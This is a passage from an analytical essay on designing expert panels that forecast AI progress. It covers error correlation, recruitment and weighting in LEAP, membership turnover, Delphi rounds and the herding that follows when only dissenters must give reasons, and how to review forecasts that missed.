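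Economic forecasters' errors are at least this strongly correlated. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) repeatedly drew random groups of different sizes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and compared the errors of their averages. They estimated correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for output growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead members were forecasting. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first five to ten members. For growth, averaging five forecasts cut the squared error by 13% to 16% compared with a single forecaster, and adding ten more cut it by only another two or three percentage points. For inflation, five forecasts cut it by 28% to 34%, and ten more cut it by another five or six points.

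These correlations come from raw errors, so they include any bias that all the economists shared. That doesn't affect the choice of panel size, since adding members removes neither shared bias nor correlated error. It's harder to know whether AI forecasters' errors are similarly correlated, because estimating this would take many resolved questions that the same people had answered. But Todd's finding that superforecasters, experts and the public all underestimated recent progress suggests that AI forecasters share a lot of error.

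Having more than ten members still has advantages. The figures are averages over all possible groups, and Diebold and colleagues point out that the best and worst groups of the same size can perform very differently. A larger panel is less likely to do badly because of who happened to be chosen. It also lets the organiser compare subgroups and can keep working if members leave.

A panel can also become more accurate even as its members' forecasts become more correlated. LEAP shows every member the same background information and past data, which Murphy and colleagues acknowledge makes forecasts less independent. But good background information also makes each forecast better. If it raises r from 0.5 to 0.6 while cutting s from 10 to 8, the floor rs² drops from 50 to about 38. A mistake in the background information, such as the outdated 2% baseline for work hours, can instead push everyone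 in the same direction and so add to b.

### Page's identity

The social scientist Scott Page popularised an identity that connects a group's error to its members' disagreement. Let fᵢ be the members' forecasts, c their average and x the outcome. A member's error, fᵢ − x, is the sum of fᵢ − c and c − x. When you square this and average over the members, the cross term vanishes, because the deviations fᵢ − c add up to zero. Rearranging gives

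(c − x)² = average of (fᵢ − x)² − average of (fᵢ − c)².

The squared error of the average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. So the average forecast never has a larger squared error than members have on average, and it has a smaller one whenever their forecasts differ.

This does not prove that a more diverse panel will be more accurate, though people sometimes take it as proof. Suppose four members forecast benchmark scores of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and the actual score is 65%. The organiser could have added one of two candidates as a fifth member. One would have forecast 35% and the other 95%, so each would have missed by 30 points.

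| Fifth member | Average individual squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 225 | 125 | 100 |
| Forecasts 35% | 360 | 164 | 196 |
| Forecasts 95% | 360 | 356 | 4 |

Both candidates are less accurate than anyone already on the panel, and both increase the spread of forecasts, but adding one nearly doubles the group's squared error while adding the other almost eliminates it. The effect depends on whether the newcomer's error offsets the error of the existing average, which the organiser can't know when sending the invitation.

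The identity is algebra and would hold even for random numbers. A group can still do worse than its best member, as in the original four, where two members missed by five points and the average missed by ten. The identity also doesn't imply that people with different jobs or nationalities will make different forecasts. It applies to averages, whereas LEAP mostly reports medians.

Together, the identity and the error formula imply that the expected variance of the forecasts around their own average, calculated with n − 1 in the denominator, is s²(1 − r). The organiser can estimate this as soon as a wave closes, but it is the part of the error that averaging reduces. The part that remains in a large panel, b² + rs², can't be estimated until questions resolve. In LEAP's first three waves, disagreement between experts made up 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and individual experts'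 uncertainty made up the rest. That is a lot of disagreement, but it does not measure how far the panel as a whole might be from the truth.

### Whom LEAP invited, and who answered

LEAP seeks experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. Its staff built a list of people eligible for invitation (a sampling frame) for each of four groups. The computer scientists were the most-cited authors on AI, a separate set of highly cited early- and mid-career authors, and lead authors of top-rated conference papers. The economists were mainly leading authors on growth, technology and AI, along with members of an existing panel of prominent American economists.

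For industry, the institute looked for contributors to the leading language models and technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. For policy, it picked research staff at random from 62 think tanks or AI programmes within them. It also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and sorted them into the four groups.

The institute expanded these lists from 1,773 names to 4,013 when it needed more respondents. Of the 881 people on the full policy list, 96 (11%) completed at least one survey, compared with 57 of the 1,640 on the industry list (3.5%). Of the 67 superforecasters the institute invited, 60 took part.

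The institute also asked invited experts to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which produced 172 more invitations. Referrals usually narrow a sample, because people recommend their friends. Asking for names on the basis of expected disagreement as well is an easy way to counteract this, and worth copying by other organisers. Referred experts had to meet the criteria for one of the other lists or have enough academic citations, but this rule excluded only seven of those who enrolled.

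The people who answered were similar to those on the initial lists in some ways but not in others:

| | Initial lists | Wave 1 respondents | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Work at a top AI laboratory | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Live in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Average experience | 14 years | 12 years | 13 years |

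Effective altruism is a movement that aims to use resources to do the most good, and many of its members work on catastrophic risks from AI. LEAP's deliberately broad definition covers anyone whose employer has received funding from the movement and anyone who works on AI safety, so the 28% is an upper bound. Top laboratories are the ten that developed the 20 models trained with the most computing power.

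To correct these imbalances, the institute uses raking, a method from opinion polling. It adjusts members' weights until one characteristic, such as age, matches its target, then does the same for the next. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier ones, so the institute repeats the process until all the characteristics roughly fit. LEAP's targets cover eight characteristics, including those in the table. One target gives each of the four professional groups a quarter of the total weight. Referred experts and people added to the lists later don't affect the targets, but their answers count.

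Weighting barely changed the results. Within each of the first three waves, at least half of the experts' median forecasts moved by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the largest shift was 0.38 standard deviations. This is only partly reassuring, because when many people answer in round numbers, a median often stays the same even if the weights change a lot.

An average would move more smoothly, but weighting would still matter only if the groups differed greatly. Cutting the share of members with ties to effective altruism from 28% to 12% changes the average by 0.16 times the gap between that group and everyone else. If that group expected a benchmark score 20 points higher than everyone else did, the average would fall by 3.2 points. Weighting also doubles the influence of laboratory staff, so if they too expect fast progress, the two corrections partly cancel out.

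The larger weakness is that weighting assumes the people who answered resemble those with the same characteristics who didn't. Fewer than 30 laboratory employees can have answered the first wave, and weighting treats their answers as representative of all their colleagues. If the busiest or best-informed people declined, doubling the others' weight won't recover the missing opinions.

Weighting members to match the lists makes LEAP a better description of what prominent experts think, but the error formula has no term for how closely a panel resembles a list of prominent people. An organiser who mainly wants accuracy has more reason to weight members by their past accuracy than by their age or continent.

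### Does profession predict forecasts?

LEAP's early results suggest that experts from different professions mostly make similar forecasts, so recruiting both economists and computer scientists may do little to vary the mistakes a panel makes. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of the four groups on 68 forecasts of AI progress, for a total of 408 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant in 32 of them (7.8%), which they considered close to what chance would produce. They saw no sign that economists were systematically sceptical or industry employees systematically optimistic.

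This evidence rules out large gaps but not moderate ones. The comparisons produced 32 significant results at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20, but the comparisons overlap so much that the excess may mean little. The groups are also small. In the second wave, for example, 57 industry professionals and 60 economists answered. If their true averages differed by 0.3 standard deviations, a standard test would miss the difference about 60% of the time.

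The categories are also broad. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so comparing all 76 with the economists gives little evidence about whether people building the most advanced models hold different views.

If the professions give nearly the same forecasts, they will have nearly the same errors, and mixing them will do little to reduce r. Mixing them may still be worthwhile, because readers are more likely to trust a panel that isn't drawn from one profession, and an economist may give reasons that a computer scientist wouldn't think of.

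Selecting people for their forecasting record makes somewhat more difference. Superforecasters expected significantly less progress than LEAP's experts on 26% of forecasts and significantly more on 4%. The median superforecaster thought self-driving cars would provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 20% for the median expert. On drug discovery, the gap ran the other way. Superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%. (How accurate each group has been is a separate matter, taken up later.)

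General outlook on AI may predict people's forecasts better than either. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, including on FrontierMath, than those who expected it later. These expectations don't have to go together, since someone could expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far away.

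An organiser can ask each new member about their timeline on joining, keep the answer on file, and publish results separately for those with short and long timelines. Readers can then see how much the pooled forecast depends on the mix. This is better than recruiting equal numbers from each group, because if outlook drives the forecasts, the choice of mix largely determines the result. A panel where 70% of members have short timelines will predict faster progress on average than one where 30% do, and the organiser has no list showing which mix is right. If almost everyone holds the same view, the organiser can ask for more referrals from the other side without setting a quota.

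### Laboratory staff

Members who work at AI laboratories know things that others don't. They may know how an unreleased model performs, how much computing power the next one will use, or which research approaches have failed. This knowledge matters most for short-range questions. For example, METR's new time-horizon record in May 2026 came from a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. An Anthropic employee who answered LEAP's question in April may already have had a good idea of how that model handled long tasks.

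Some LEAP members skip questions because they have inside information. This is proper, but it means the best-informed people can be missing from the questions they know most about. The organiser should publish how many members skipped each question for this reason. A sudden rise in that number might be informative, but if members realised this, some would have to answer or skip strategically to protect their employer's secrets.

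Employees of AI laboratories have conflicts of interest as panel members. Those who own shares gain if investors expect rapid progress, and they may prefer to think that their work is succeeding. People who expect slow progress are probably less likely to join a laboratory, so its staff may be optimistic even without a financial motive. A laboratory also influences the outcomes being forecast, because it decides when to release a model and how much computing power to use on a test. An employee who knows about those decisions could win an accuracy prize with little forecasting skill.

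Murphy and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that LEAP offers a view free from the financial incentives that may distort what laboratory leaders say in public, because the panel has at least 20 members from five leading AI companies. But members have much less opportunity to influence investors through an answer pooled with hundreds of others than through an interview.

Frontier Watch avoids these conflicts by banning laboratory employees, which makes sense because they would be grading their own company's products. A forecasting panel that excluded them would lose their knowledge to prevent a distortion that is probably small. If laboratory staff have 16% of the weight and forecast 20 points higher than everyone else, including them raises the average by 3.2 points.

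I think the organiser should include laboratory staff, require all members to declare their employer and any shares they own, and publish each pooled forecast with and without laboratory staff so that readers can see the difference. If the two versions differ widely, readers will need the members' reasons to judge whether knowledge or self-interest explains the gap. Members shouldn't forecast their own employer's release dates or revenue.

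### When a change of members looks like a change of opinion

Some members will leave a panel however carefully an organiser recruits them. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by 4% between the second and third. The 23% figure doesn't quite match the published counts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, and only 339 completed any of the first three waves, so the fall should be at most 18%. The two sources may count completions differently. Either way, most of the loss came between the first two waves, presumably from people who tried one survey and decided it wasn't worth the time.

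Losses differed between groups. Of the 68 economists who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 60 (88%) answered the second, compared with 57 of the 76 industry experts (75%). Between the second and third surveys, completions fell by 1.7% among economists and 7.2% among policy researchers.

Uneven losses of members can produce false trends in a panel's forecasts. In this invented example, a panel of five forecasts the same benchmark score in spring and again in autumn. Between the two rounds, member A leaves and member F joins.

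| Member | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | – |
| B | 40% | 36% |
| C | 60% | 56% |
| D | 70% | 66% |
| E | 80% | 76% |
| F | – | 86% |
| Average of all answers | 56% | 64% |
| Average of B, C, D and E | 62.5% | 58.5% |

Everyone who answered twice became more pessimistic, by four points, but the published average rose by eight because the panel's membership changed. Losing A added 6.5 points to the average, and gaining F added 5.5. A journalist would report the rise as experts becoming more optimistic.

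Members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters stay for 15 quarters on average, but some stay for only one and others for as many as 125. Engelberg, Manski and Williams documented the panel's changing membership in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*. They warn against studying only average forecasts when nobody knows what determines who takes part, and recommend following individual forecasters over time. Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in the European Central Bank's panel, where members also skip rounds and reappear after long gaps. They find that the usual fixes, such as averaging the forecasts that were submitted or filling in missing ones by simple rules, can produce artificial jumps in the combined forecast.

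Skipping could be a particular problem for a panel like LEAP, because each wave has a theme. If economists skip a wave on mathematics and computer scientists skip one on jobs, the mix of respondents changes with the subject. Raking by profession corrects for this, but not for people skipping subjects that don't interest them.

The simplest remedy is a matched sample, which uses only people who answered both times. The Forecasting Research Institute used one to measure the rise in members' expectations of AI's impact by 2040. The sample covered roughly two thirds of the experts and superforecasters who had taken part in the early waves. In the full expert panel, the average probability of an impact at least as great as a "technology of the millennium" also rose, from 32% in the first wave to 35% in the eighth. Because expectations rose in the matched sample, a change in membership can't explain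 the whole upward shift.

Matched samples leave out people who quit, who may have changed their minds differently from those who stayed. They also shrink, and after enough years nobody may remain from the first wave. The organiser can deal with the shrinkage by calculating the change between each pair of consecutive waves from everyone who answered both, then adding up the changes. In the example, F would not affect the spring-to-autumn change but would count in the next one. Errors in the individual steps accumulate, so a series built this way becomes less reliable over long periods.

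Turnover affects accuracy as well as trends. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, found that members of the European Central Bank's panel differed systematically in performance. If weaker forecasters tend to leave, a panel's scores can improve from year to year without any member getting better. The organiser should therefore compare the same people's scores over time, as with their opinions.

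### Should an organiser rotate members on purpose?

An organiser could keep the same people for as long as they are willing, or replace some of them on a fixed schedule. Keeping them helps because AI questions often take years to resolve, and a member who leaves after two years may never build up a useful track record. Long-serving members also learn from their results, and keeping them lets the organiser measure how slowly the panel revises its forecasts. Each replacement takes the organiser time, especially when few invited experts respond.

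The main argument for rotating members is that expertise in AI goes out of date quickly. LEAP built its initial lists from citations, conference papers, company rankings and think-tank staff lists. People who lead the field in 2028 may have been students when those lists were compiled. Long-serving members may also grow tired, or start to think alike after seeing each other's results for years. A panel that replaces only the members who quit will gradually come to overrepresent people who enjoy answering surveys.

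Planned rotation also helps with the problem Engelberg and colleagues warned about, which is that averages mislead because nobody knows why members come and go. If the organiser chooses by lot who leaves, those leaving are a random sample of the panel, so their departure adds noise but no bias. Suppose a panel has 200 members whose forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the organiser replaces 50 of them with people drawn at random from the same population. The swap alone would typically move the average by about one point. The organiser can report that margin beside the trend, which isn't possible when 50 people quit for unknown reasons.

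New members may hold different opinions from old ones because the field has changed. The full panel's average can then shift even if no member changes their mind. That shift is real and worth reporting, but the published results should also show the change among members who stayed. Organisers should choose replacements at random from an updated list for the same professional group. Replacing a departing sceptic with another sceptic would keep the series smooth, but only by holding the balance of opinion at whatever it was when the panel began.

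For AI, I think a mix of open-ended and fixed terms is best, though there is no direct test of it. Half the members could stay as long as they wish, which would preserve long track records and a stable matched sample. The others could serve three-year terms, with a third replaced each year. At the start, the organiser would draw lots to decide which of them serve one, two or three years. Only a sixth of the panel would then be replaced by design between annual repeats, so most members could answer both times.

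Recruits should answer the recurring questions as soon as they join, but the organiser should leave those answers out of the headline forecast for one wave. That way, recruits who quit after a single survey, as many seem to have done with LEAP, won't affect the published series. People who leave should get one last short survey with the same recurring questions. Comparing their answers with those of the members who stay would show whether the panel is disproportionately losing people with particular views.

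## Requiring reasons when forecasts deviate

In LEAP's first wave, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also co-wrote the LEAP paper, forecast that self-driving cars would provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, compared with the median expert's 7.3%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he said that regulation and the work of expanding city by city would slow adoption. He guessed that other members expected the cars to spread about as fast as AI improves.

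Mayland assumed that self-driving cars' share of trips, which was 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024, would double every year. That gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. To reach the group's 7.3% in 2027, the share would have to triple every year. Mayland was the outlier even though he was following the trend. An organiser who asked only outliers for reasons would have questioned him, but would not have asked the others why growth would speed up until 2027 and then slow to only about 40% a year, as their median of 20% for 2030 implies.

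On the Millennium Prize question, Mayland gave a 40% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the problems by 2030, while the medians for experts and superforecasters were both about 20%. His main reason was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland thought others might not have seen the remark, or might have given more weight to the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules. The institute took seven years to recognise the only solution so far. If it took that long again, a solution would have had to appear in 2023 to count by the end of 2030.

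An organiser could send the remark and the rules to the whole panel and ask for new forecasts. If the others raised their forecasts, they had probably been missing information. If they had already seen the remark and kept their forecasts, the disagreement would be about how far to trust Hassabis, which more information of the same kind wouldn't settle.

LEAP asks members for forecasts and reasons together, once per wave. Members can compare themselves with the group only after the institute publishes the results, so they don't know whether they are outliers when they write. According to Murphy and colleagues, experts wrote more than 460,000 words of rationales in the first three waves, an average of 92 per rationale. Only 8% of the experts' rationales exceeded 200 words, compared with 23% of the superforecasters'. The institute analyses the rationales to find out why members disagree, and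 awards the best ones the separate prizes described earlier. But reading all the experts' rationales at 250 words a minute would take about 31 hours, so members of any panel this size would have to rely on someone's summary or selection.

### The Delphi rounds of 1964

The Delphi method lets members answer one another before the organiser settles the final forecast. In an early large example, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer questioned six panels at RAND about the next fifty years. Of the 82 participants, 42 worked for RAND or advised it. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart, and an average of 14.5 people replied each time.

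Members of the science panel first listed inventions and breakthroughs that they thought the world needed and could achieve within fifty years, and the organisers condensed the answers into 49 items. In the second round, members spread their probability for each item over a series of periods. The organisers used these probabilities to work out the year by which each member thought the item had an even chance of happening, then calculated the median and quartiles of those years across the panel.

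The organisers judged that members roughly agreed on dates for ten items. In the third round they announced these dates and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to say why. They picked 17 of the other items for further work, reworded some of them, and showed members a range of years for each. Members gave a new date for each item and had to write a reason only if the date fell outside the range. In the fourth round members saw the majority's view beside the minority's reasons and answered once more.

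The table shows the median year for three items, with the lower and upper quartiles in brackets. The third comes from the automation panel, which followed much the same procedure.

| Item | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of some hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide use of drugs to change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |
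| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | Different question | 1995 (1985–2025) | 1990 (1984–2000) |

The panel did not always move towards the forecasts of members who gave written reasons. The minority argued that wide use of personality drugs was at least fifty years away, because research had barely begun and public hostility would cause delays. After the panel read this, its median forecast was 17 years earlier than before.

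The IQ item originally asked about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth. Gordon and Helmer changed it to ask about a machine that could understand standard IQ tests, then specified that "understand" meant only responding to printed questions in English, possibly with diagrams. Some of the agreement therefore came from asking a clearer and easier question.

Computers could not handle a broad range of such questions in ordinary English until large language models arrived around 2020, so the final median was at least three decades too early. The last round made the forecast worse by moving the median five years earlier and cutting the upper quartile from 2025, which was at least plausible, to 2000. The automation panel never agreed on when people would be able to extend their intelligence by connecting their brains directly to a computer. Its quartiles ran from 1985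 to 2600, a less impressive result that better reflected what its members knew.

On the questions the study repeated, the distance between the quartiles typically shrank to five eighths of its original size. Gordon and Helmer warned against reading too much into this, because they had dropped many contested questions, reworded others, and lost and gained panel members. News also came in between rounds. The panel on war gave lower chances of a major war in January 1964 than in June 1963, which the organisers attributed to events in those seven months. Nobody who answered both times had raised their ten-year estimate.

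They also conceded that they should have pressed the minority harder for reasons and let other members criticise those reasons, even if it took another round. They wrote that the panel should in principle reject an unusual opinion only if the person who holds it fails to justify it, but they had dropped some of these opinions early.

The Delphi study of AI risks described earlier leaves unclear how its repeated rounds affected the experts' ratings. Before the second and third rounds, Saeri and colleagues showed the experts charts of everyone's ratings and the optional, anonymous reasons, with summaries that the researchers had prepared partly with language models. The article's main text reports the ratings and where the experts agreed, but it doesn't compare the first round with the last. The researchers have published their data, so others can make the comparison.

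The later questionnaires came with each expert's earlier answers already filled in, so an unchanged answer may mean that the expert reconsidered and kept it, or clicked past it without reconsidering. Also, 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds. If people with unusual views were more likely to leave, agreement would have grown without anyone changing their mind.

### Experiments with shared reasons

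Delphi panels have a good record in controlled comparisons. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed studies that compared Delphi with simply averaging separate answers. Delphi was more accurate in twelve, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it was more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one and about equal in two. But many of these studies used students answering general-knowledge questions, and several gave members the group's numbers without reasons.

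In an earlier experiment, *The Impact of Task Characteristics on the Performance of Structured Group Forecasting Techniques* (1996), Rowe and Wright tested the effect of seeing reasons separately from the effect of seeing averages. One set of participants answered again without feedback, another saw the group's average answers, and another saw other people's reasons but no averages. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer. The others made larger changes that didn't tend to improve accuracy. A large movement between a panel's rounds therefore isn't evidence that its members have learned anything.

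The largest field test comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how volunteers were randomly assigned to forecast alone or in online teams whose members shared information and debated their reasons. The teams were more accurate, by 23% in the first year according to Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015).

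Team members could also share news, correct one another's misreadings and encourage one another to keep forecasts up to date, so giving reasons can't explain the whole gain. Most of the tournament's questions resolved within months, so forecasters soon learned whose arguments were good. Members of an AI panel may wait years to find out.

### When only dissenters have to explain

Gordon and Helmer asked for a reason only from members whose date fell outside the range. The rule saves time, but a member with an unusual forecast can avoid giving a reason by moving the forecast just inside the range. This is herding, because the forecast moves towards the group's without any new evidence.

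The scoring rule does little to prevent this. As shown earlier, a member who believes the probability is q and reports p adds (p − q)² to their expected Brier score. If the range ends at 20%, a member who believes 30% but reports 20% adds only 0.01. If the panel paid members $100 for each point they took off their Brier score, that member would lose an expected $1. At the rate LEAP pays its experts, the five minutes spent writing a reason are worth about $19, so the panel would have to pay about $1,900 a point for the member to break even by reporting 30%. Most experts don't make this calculation, but a busy one can easily decide that 20% is close enough.

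If members change their forecasts to avoid giving reasons, the panel's median may not change. Suppose five members forecast time horizons of 2.5, 3, 3.4, 4 and 9 hours, and the organiser requires reasons for any forecast outside the range of 3 to 4 hours. If the lowest forecast rises to 3 hours and the highest falls to 4, the median stays at 3.4 hours. The average falls from 4.4 to 3.5 hours, and the organiser never learns why one member expected 9.

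Two well-known experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether seeing other people's answers makes a group less accurate. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as its crime figures. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between answers they saw either nothing, the group's average or everyone's answers, depending on the question. When they saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the groups became no more accurate.

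Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a larger online experiment with 1,360 people, most of whom could see answers from others in their group. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a pictured meal, then revised their answers twice. When everyone could see the same number of other people's answers, the group's average became more accurate. When everyone could see one central person's answer, the group moved towards it, whether or not it was accurate.

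Both experiments found that estimates converged. What happens to the average depends on who does the moving. Let fᵢ be the members' first forecasts and c their average, and suppose that member i moves a fraction aᵢ of the way towards c. The new average is

c − average of aᵢ(fᵢ − c).

If everyone moves the same fraction of the way toward the group average, the average doesn't change, so the group looks more certain but is no more accurate. In Becker and colleagues' evenly connected groups, the average improved because people with better estimates tended to revise them less.

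Suppose four members forecast 2, 3, 4 and 7 hours, for an average of 4, and the outcome is 6. If the member who said 7 keeps that forecast while the others move halfway to the average, the new average is 4.4 hours. If that member moves halfway while the others keep their forecasts, the average drops to 3.6. A rule that requires reasons only from dissenters puts pressure on whoever is furthest from the group, here the most accurate member. This is a particular danger for AI panels if, as Todd argued, most forecasters have been underestimating progress.

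Neither experiment tested a rule requiring reasons, since participants gave none. Some forecasters also exaggerate to get noticed, which has the opposite effect. But an organiser can remove much of the pressure with little effort.

Anonymity stops members from following a famous colleague, though they can still follow the majority. Gordon and Helmer themselves described the feedback as a mild form of anonymous social pressure. The organiser should therefore collect each member's first forecast before showing them anyone else's, and keep it permanently. Paying for the accuracy of both the first and the final forecast gives members a reason to take the first one seriously. The organiser can then compare the accuracy of the two forecasts as questions resolve to find out whether the second round helps.

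Everyone should give a reason with that first forecast, as in LEAP. Two or three sentences would usually be enough to name the main evidence and what would change the member's mind. In the second round, members would see the group's quartiles and a selection of reasons from both ends and the middle. Members who changed their forecast would say which argument persuaded them, and those who kept a forecast outside the interquartile range would say why the arguments had not persuaded them. To make agreeing as much work as disagreeing, those who kept a forecast inside the range would have to answer one of the reasons from outside it.

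This would be too much work for every question in every wave. An organiser could do it for the two questions with the widest disagreement and use the others as a comparison. A better test would show a random half of the panel only the quartiles, and the other half the reasons as well. If the second half's forecasts improved more, reading the reasons would have been worth the members' time.

### Explaining a departure from the trend

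LEAP's time-horizon question shows that an organiser who asks only outliers for reasons can miss a lot. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 among experts and 3 among the public. With the groups this close, few members would have had to explain their forecasts to the others.

The forecasts imply a rate of progress that can be compared with past rates. Going from the starting record of 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours in the 255 days from 20 April to 31 December takes log₂(3.4/1.5) = 1.18 doublings. That is one doubling every 216 days, close to the older seven-month trend. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the recent doubling time for METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. At that rate, the record would reach about 6 hours by the end of the year.

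Members could have reached 3.4 hours in several ways. Some may have continued the seven-month trend because it rested on more years of data. Others may have known that recent progress was faster and expected it to slow down. Others may have just doubled the baseline on the screen and added a little. The median is the same in each case, but the members should react differently to new evidence. Evidence that the faster pace was continuing would count against a forecast of a slowdown, while someone who had doubled the baseline would have no stated view to revise.

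On 8 May, METR reported a new record of 3 hours and 6 minutes. On the experts' implied path, the record would not have reached that level until early December, and even on the faster path, not until the end of August.

The new record also shows that a trend baseline depends on more than the rate. The table continues the trend to the end of 2026 from each of the two records:

| Starting record | Doubling every 216 days | Doubling every 4.2 months |
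|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours on 20 April | 3.4 hours | 6.0 hours |
| 3.1 hours on 8 May | 6.6 hours | 11.2 hours |

Starting 18 days later makes slightly more difference than switching to the faster rate. Both starting points bias the forecast, because records jump when a strong new model appears. A line drawn from the latest jump tends to be too high, and one drawn from a record that has stood for months tends to be too low. Fitting a line through many past records avoids this, but someone must then decide how many years to include.

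The median answers to two of the eighth wave's questions also imply an abrupt slowdown. Asked when an AI system would achieve 80% success on tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, the median expert answered 2030. But if the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 were right and progress continued at the same rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027. Reaching eight hours during 2030 instead would require only 1.23 doublings in three to four years, or one every 29 to 39 months. The medians therefore imply that progress will become four or five times slower almost as soon as 2026 ends.

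The superforecasters' median date was 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown, with a doubling time of 10 to 20 months after 2026.

There may be good explanations for the slowdown. The two medians can come from different people, and a test on tasks of eight hours or more is harder than one on tasks of exactly eight. Some members may have expected shortages of computing power or data later in the decade. Others may have doubted that anyone would have enough long tasks to measure such a system. Or many may not have checked that their answers were consistent. An organiser can find out by having the survey calculate each member's implied doubling times and show them to the member before submission. The member would then revise an answer or explain the slowdown.

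Good reasons for departing from a trend can still produce a worse forecast than the trend. The RAND study's population panel forecast that the world would have about 5.1 billion people in 2000, well below a simple continuation of past growth. Its members expected food supplies to grow too slowly and birth control to spread. Birth rates did fall, but the population reached about 6.1 billion. At 2% growth a year, roughly the rate of the early 1960s, the panel's starting figure of 3.1 billion would have grown to 6.4 billion. The panel was right that growth would slow, but expected it too soon. Gordon and Helmer wondered at the time whether another round or two of examining the reasons would have changed the forecast.

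Requiring reasons only from members who leave the baseline would repeat the mistake of questioning only dissenters, and it would favour the organiser's preferred baseline. A better rule for the time-horizon question would be to publish both a slow and a fast line before the wave opens, with the starting record and the years of data behind each. Every member would then say which line they started from and why they moved away from it, if they did. With lines at 3.4 and 6 hours, no forecast can be close to both, so every member would have a choice to explain.

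### Reviewing forecasts that missed

Only the last kind of deviation, between the forecast and the outcome, can show that a reason was wrong. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the official forecasts for the government's budgets and has a legal duty to assess their accuracy. When government borrowing differs from the forecast, its *Forecast Evaluation Report* divides the gap into errors about the economy, the effects of policies that ministers announced later, and errors in the OBR's own models of taxes and spending. This separates model errors, which the OBR can correct, from the effects of policies it could not have been expected to foresee.

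The reviews also compare misses over several years. After the financial crisis, the OBR repeatedly forecast that British productivity growth would recover towards its earlier rate, and growth repeatedly fell short. Any single miss could have had its own cause, but by 2017 the pattern was too consistent for that, and in November the OBR cut its forecast of underlying productivity growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year. An AI panel should likewise look for misses in the same direction across many questions before it accepts a separate explanation for each.

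The same kind of breakdown would work for time horizons. Suppose the record at the end of 2026 is 9 hours, against the experts' median of 3.4. The forecast would have been too low by log₂(9/3.4) = 1.40 doublings. By 8 May, the new model was already 0.96 doublings ahead of the experts' implied path. About two thirds of the miss would come from that single model, which METR measured 18 days after the survey opened. The other 0.44 doublings would come from later progress that was faster than the experts' path implied.

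Those two parts call for different corrections. For the first, the organiser might ask members to allow for models that laboratories have built but outsiders have not yet measured. The second would suggest that members had chosen too slow a rate. Calling the whole miss "unexpectedly rapid progress" would be accurate but would not help anyone improve their next forecast.

A diagnosis of a missed forecast also has to be testable. Forecasters often say after a miss that they were right but too early. That doesn't excuse the RAND automation panel's miss on IQ tests, because the panel was asked when machines would learn to answer such questions, and they learned later than it forecast. An explanation such as "members used the seven-month rate and ignored the faster recent one" can be checked against the rationales members wrote at the time. If most of those rationales mention the faster rate and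 give reasons for discounting it, the explanation is wrong.

For this purpose, the most useful part of a rationale is often what Mayland calls a pre-mortem, in which the forecaster imagines having been wrong and asks why. He thought his forecast for self-driving cars would most likely prove too low if regulators were permissive and Tesla turned large numbers of existing cars into robotaxis, and would prove too high if a serious accident led to a backlash. If the share in 2027 is far above 2.2% for the reason he gave, he foresaw the cause but gave it too little weight. If the reason is different, he overlooked something, and the organiser can ask whether other members saw it.

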